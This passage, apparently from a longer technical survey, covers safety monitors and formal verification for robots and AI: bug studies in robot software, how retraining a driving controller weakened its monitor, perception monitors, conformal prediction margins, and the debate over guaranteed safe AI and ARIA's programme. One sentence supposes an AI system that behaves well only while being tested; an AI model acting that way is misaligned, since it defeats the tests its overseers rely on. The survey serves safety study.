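| C, robot middleware | 8 | 4 |
| D, robot middleware | 1 | 1 |
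| E, robot that assists people | 3 | 1 |
| ArduPilot, drone software | 16 | 2 |
| Fetch, warehouse robot | 12 | 4 |
| TurtleBot, small rover | 5 | 2 |
| Niryo One, robot arm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 75 | 38 |

The paper's text gives different figures for systems B and C, but on either count every system had at least one such bug. The results do not show that half of all robot bugs are of this kind, because the paper includes only systems the team had tested with invariants, and it counts bugs differently for mature systems and for the rest. System A also accounts for 22 of the 38 bugs. It was the only proprietary system that came with a concrete safety specification, so the testers had more to check.

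For the other systems, the researchers derived invariants from the documentation or from normal behaviour. If nobody had specified how often a program should send messages, for example, they could flag any gap three times longer than the longest normal one. They found potential infinite loops in system A using a limit estimated this way. If a message about an obstacle reaches the planner too late, there may be no safe path left.

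Several systems broke their speed limits when they received a negative speed or the special value NaN ("not a number"). Zizyte and colleagues suspect that a naive comparison is the cause. A program that rejects a command only if the speed is greater than 1 m/s accepts −5 m/s. It also accepts NaN, because "NaN is greater than 1" evaluates to false.

ArduPilot exceeded its speed limit even with unaltered messages. If the limit is 1 m/s and a drone flies at 0.9 m/s both forwards and sideways, its actual speed is 1.27 m/s. It then needs 62% more room to stop than it would at the limit.

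On the Niryo One, an invalid joystick message made the simulated arm hit the robot's body. The testers found a similar bug in system E and reported it. The developers did not fix it, and the robot later damaged its gripper or tool beyond repair. (Elsewhere in the paper, the team writes that developers fixed every reported bug.)

*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 bugs in the interactions between components, or between a robot and its surroundings, and analysed 121 of them in detail. The bugs arose from configuration, timing, differences between devices and changing environments, and they affected everything from perception to task execution. A proof about a single controller would not cover most of these interactions.

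A model can also become wrong after the robot enters service. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. For each claim, they ask what evidence could undermine it later, then specify what to monitor and what should trigger a response. For example, test results for a self-driving car depend on the claim that the test vehicle resembles the cars on the road. A report that someone has modified those cars is evidence against the claim, even if no car has had an accident. Other warning signs are software updates and a rise in missed detections across the fleet.

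### When training weakens the monitor

Retraining the main controller is another change that can undermine a safety argument. Engineers might measure how often a controller gets into danger and, separately, the monitor's coverage, which is the share of dangerous situations it resolves. If a controller would crash once every 100 km and the monitor prevents 90% of crashes, one crash per 1,000 km remains. The 90% figure may not hold when a better controller replaces the one it was measured with.

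In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed why this can go wrong. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. A separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random seeds.

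The researchers first ran each scenario without the monitor. They then replayed the runs that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds. This kept the earlier part of each run identical, so the monitor could not avoid a crash just by delaying the car.

The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles. The paper's rates have been converted to crashes per 100 km.

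| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the monitor | 69 | 51 |
| Crashes the monitor prevents | 52 | 31 |
| Crashes that remain | 17 | 20 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |

The fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Training had removed many crashes that the monitor could have prevented. This alone would have lowered the monitor's coverage without making the car more dangerous. But the crashes that the monitor could not prevent also rose from 17 to 20.

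With the monitor, the fifth version crashed more often than the second at all four traffic levels. It averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre across these levels. Assuming unchanged coverage would have led to a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about once every two to three kilometres, far more often than any car on sale. The simulation also left out crashes that the monitor might cause, for instance by braking in front of another car. Training did help overall, since the fifth version with its monitor was safer than the first.

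The result seems to conflict with the Simplex architecture, which lets a team retrain the main controller without repeating the safety proof. That proof covers every command the controller might give, but only in situations that fit the model. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had no such proof, and even a proven monitor may fail in situations outside its model. The controller affects how often those situations arise, so the team has to test the whole system again after retraining.

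### Is there a person within 2 metres?

A laser scanner can check the condition "no object within 2 m" without a neural network, but a robot that follows this rule also stops for walls and shelves. To enforce "no person within 2 m", the robot must recognise people, and a camera supplies only the brightness and colour of pixels. The monitor therefore depends on a neural network, which may fail to detect someone standing in the robot's path.

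No one can write an exact specification of what a person looks like and prove that the network meets it. Ferreira and colleagues describe several situations in which such networks fail:

- The object belongs to no category that the network knows, like the dog.
- Fog, darkness or a faulty camera changes the image.
- A familiar object looks unusual, such as an overturned truck or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the training images came from summer.
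- Somebody deliberately alters the scene, for instance by painting lines on the road.
- The image is ordinary and the network simply makes a mistake.

Monitors for neural networks look for signs of trouble at different points.

| What the monitor examines | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image statistics, such as noise and brightness | Sensor faults, bad weather, water on the lens | Misses unfamiliar objects and subtle changes |
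| How well a second network can reconstruct the image | Images unlike the training data | The second network may have learned different features from the one it checks |
| Activity inside the network | Patterns that did not occur in training | Nobody knows in advance which layers to examine |
| The network's stated confidence | Some unfamiliar, noisy or manipulated images | Less good at finding actual mistakes, and mainly for classification |
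| Variation between repeated runs of the network | Uncertain predictions | Too slow, or too unreliable for safety |

Many of these methods detect unfamiliar images, which is a different task from detecting errors. A network may recognise a person correctly in an unusual picture and miss one in an ordinary picture. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. In an earlier comparison, Ferreira found that several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

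Even a reliable check on the label "person" would not ensure that the robot obeys the 2 m rule, because the network may recognise someone correctly and still place them at 2.5 m when they are at 1.5 m. Some errors pose no immediate danger, such as a slow robot failing to detect a person 30 m away, so a monitor can focus on the speeds and distances at which a mistake could lead to a collision.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

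Conformal prediction, which set the thresholds of the filters for the ball in a maze, can also turn a network's past distance errors into a safety margin. Suppose engineers take 99 pictures of people at known distances, record how much the network overestimates each distance, and find that the 95th smallest error is 0.4 m. If the next picture comes from the same conditions, the ranking argument used for those filters gives at least a 95% chance that its error is no more than 0.4 m. The robot can then treat every person as 0.4 m closer than the network reports, and act when the reported distance falls below 2.4 m.

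The calculation requires no knowledge of how the network works or how the errors are distributed. But a missed person counts as an infinitely large error, so if the network misses five or more of the 99 people, no finite margin can reach 95%.

A 95% guarantee is also much weaker than an invariant. A camera that takes ten pictures a second could exceed the margin once every two seconds on average and still meet the guarantee. With this method, a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 calibration pictures. To account for repeated chances to fail, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the first unsafe state in each run to bound the probability of an error over a whole run.

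The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the calibration cases without looking out of place. Calibration pictures taken in sunshine therefore do not support a guarantee for fog. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average across conditions. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) therefore adapts the margin to the context, widening it in difficult scenes and narrowing it in easy ones.

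A robot can also break the assumption through its own behaviour. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people walk differently when a robot changes its route, so a margin calibrated on the old route may no longer hold. One remedy adjusts the margin continually, but it reaches the promised safety rate only as a long-run average, and a robot crossing a crowd cannot wait that long. The paper's own method simulates how people would respond to each new plan and recalculates the margin, so the guarantee depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

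### Guarantees for AI in general

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending model-based guarantees from machines such as aircraft and cars to AI systems in general. They argue that testing cannot rule out rare failures or a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Their proposal has three parts, and the trolley supplies a simple example of each:

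- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, as the equations for distance and speed do for the trolley.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as never hitting the wall.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the model, as KeYmaera X does. Its result may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

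The world model could range from a neural simulator that nobody understands to a set of equations derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect an accurate, readable model of human behaviour, so the model can allow a range of behaviour, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of it. Safety proofs for robots already do this when they allow a person to walk in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s.

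Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has an adequate model of the parts of the world that matter. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it guaranteed only that the program was free of certain bugs, not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

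The gap is wider for biology. Some people hope to prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a harmful sequence. Dickson argues that predicting the harm would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise thinks such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

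A model also needs data about the starting state, which may be impossible to collect. Even a perfect proof about a DNA machine would not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need continual physical inspections.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that takes ten steps a second, this lower bound over an hour is 96.5% if ε is one in a million, but 2.7% if ε is one in ten thousand. The reply therefore helps only if people can show that the model is very accurate.

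They also argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build models, but it does not make any particular model good enough. Their third reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a system may be able to predict the world without people being able to extract a model they can check.

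Others say the critics attack too ambitious a goal. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that a machine could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens, and that proving this does not require simulating a body. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple similarly says that a model need not forecast the weather years ahead to help prove that three simultaneous hurricanes are unlikely. Dalrymple would also rather verify that a factory can make only protective masks than prove a genetic sequence harmless.

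These narrower goals avoid much of the objection but give up much of the original ambition. A robot can allow for every way a person might walk because walking speed has a limit, but there is no comparable limit on what people might do with a chatbot's advice. If the model allows every possible reaction, some will cause harm, so the verifier can approve almost nothing. Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12% of economic output comes from tasks with specifications tight enough to leave an AI no room to misbehave.

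The main test of the proposal so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, who led the programme at first, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because ordinary AI models were improving faster than expected. The revised plan by Ammann, who now leads the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million set aside for that work to general tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement to use AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" is less likely than before.

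The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove software and hardware secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Existing physical projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Dalrymple said in the interview that the work on world models was still mostly theory, with useful tools expected at the end of 2027. The programme has therefore not yet answered the objection about modelling the open world.

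Software is a more promising place to start. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. AI can now write many of the proofs, as it did for KeYmaera X, but the statement it proves must still be the right one. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no sound verifier can settle every case, however much computing power it has, because some cases contain more information than its rules can capture. Engineers can often avoid this limit by designing systems that are simple enough to verify.

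Choosing the right statement remains difficult even for today's AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on language models. Run-time monitoring was the only approach in commercial use, and its guarantees covered one or a few steps. In one study, agents did not reliably complete their tasks safely even when most unsafe actions were blocked. Programs that translated English requirements into logic usually produced valid formulas, but often with the wrong meaning.
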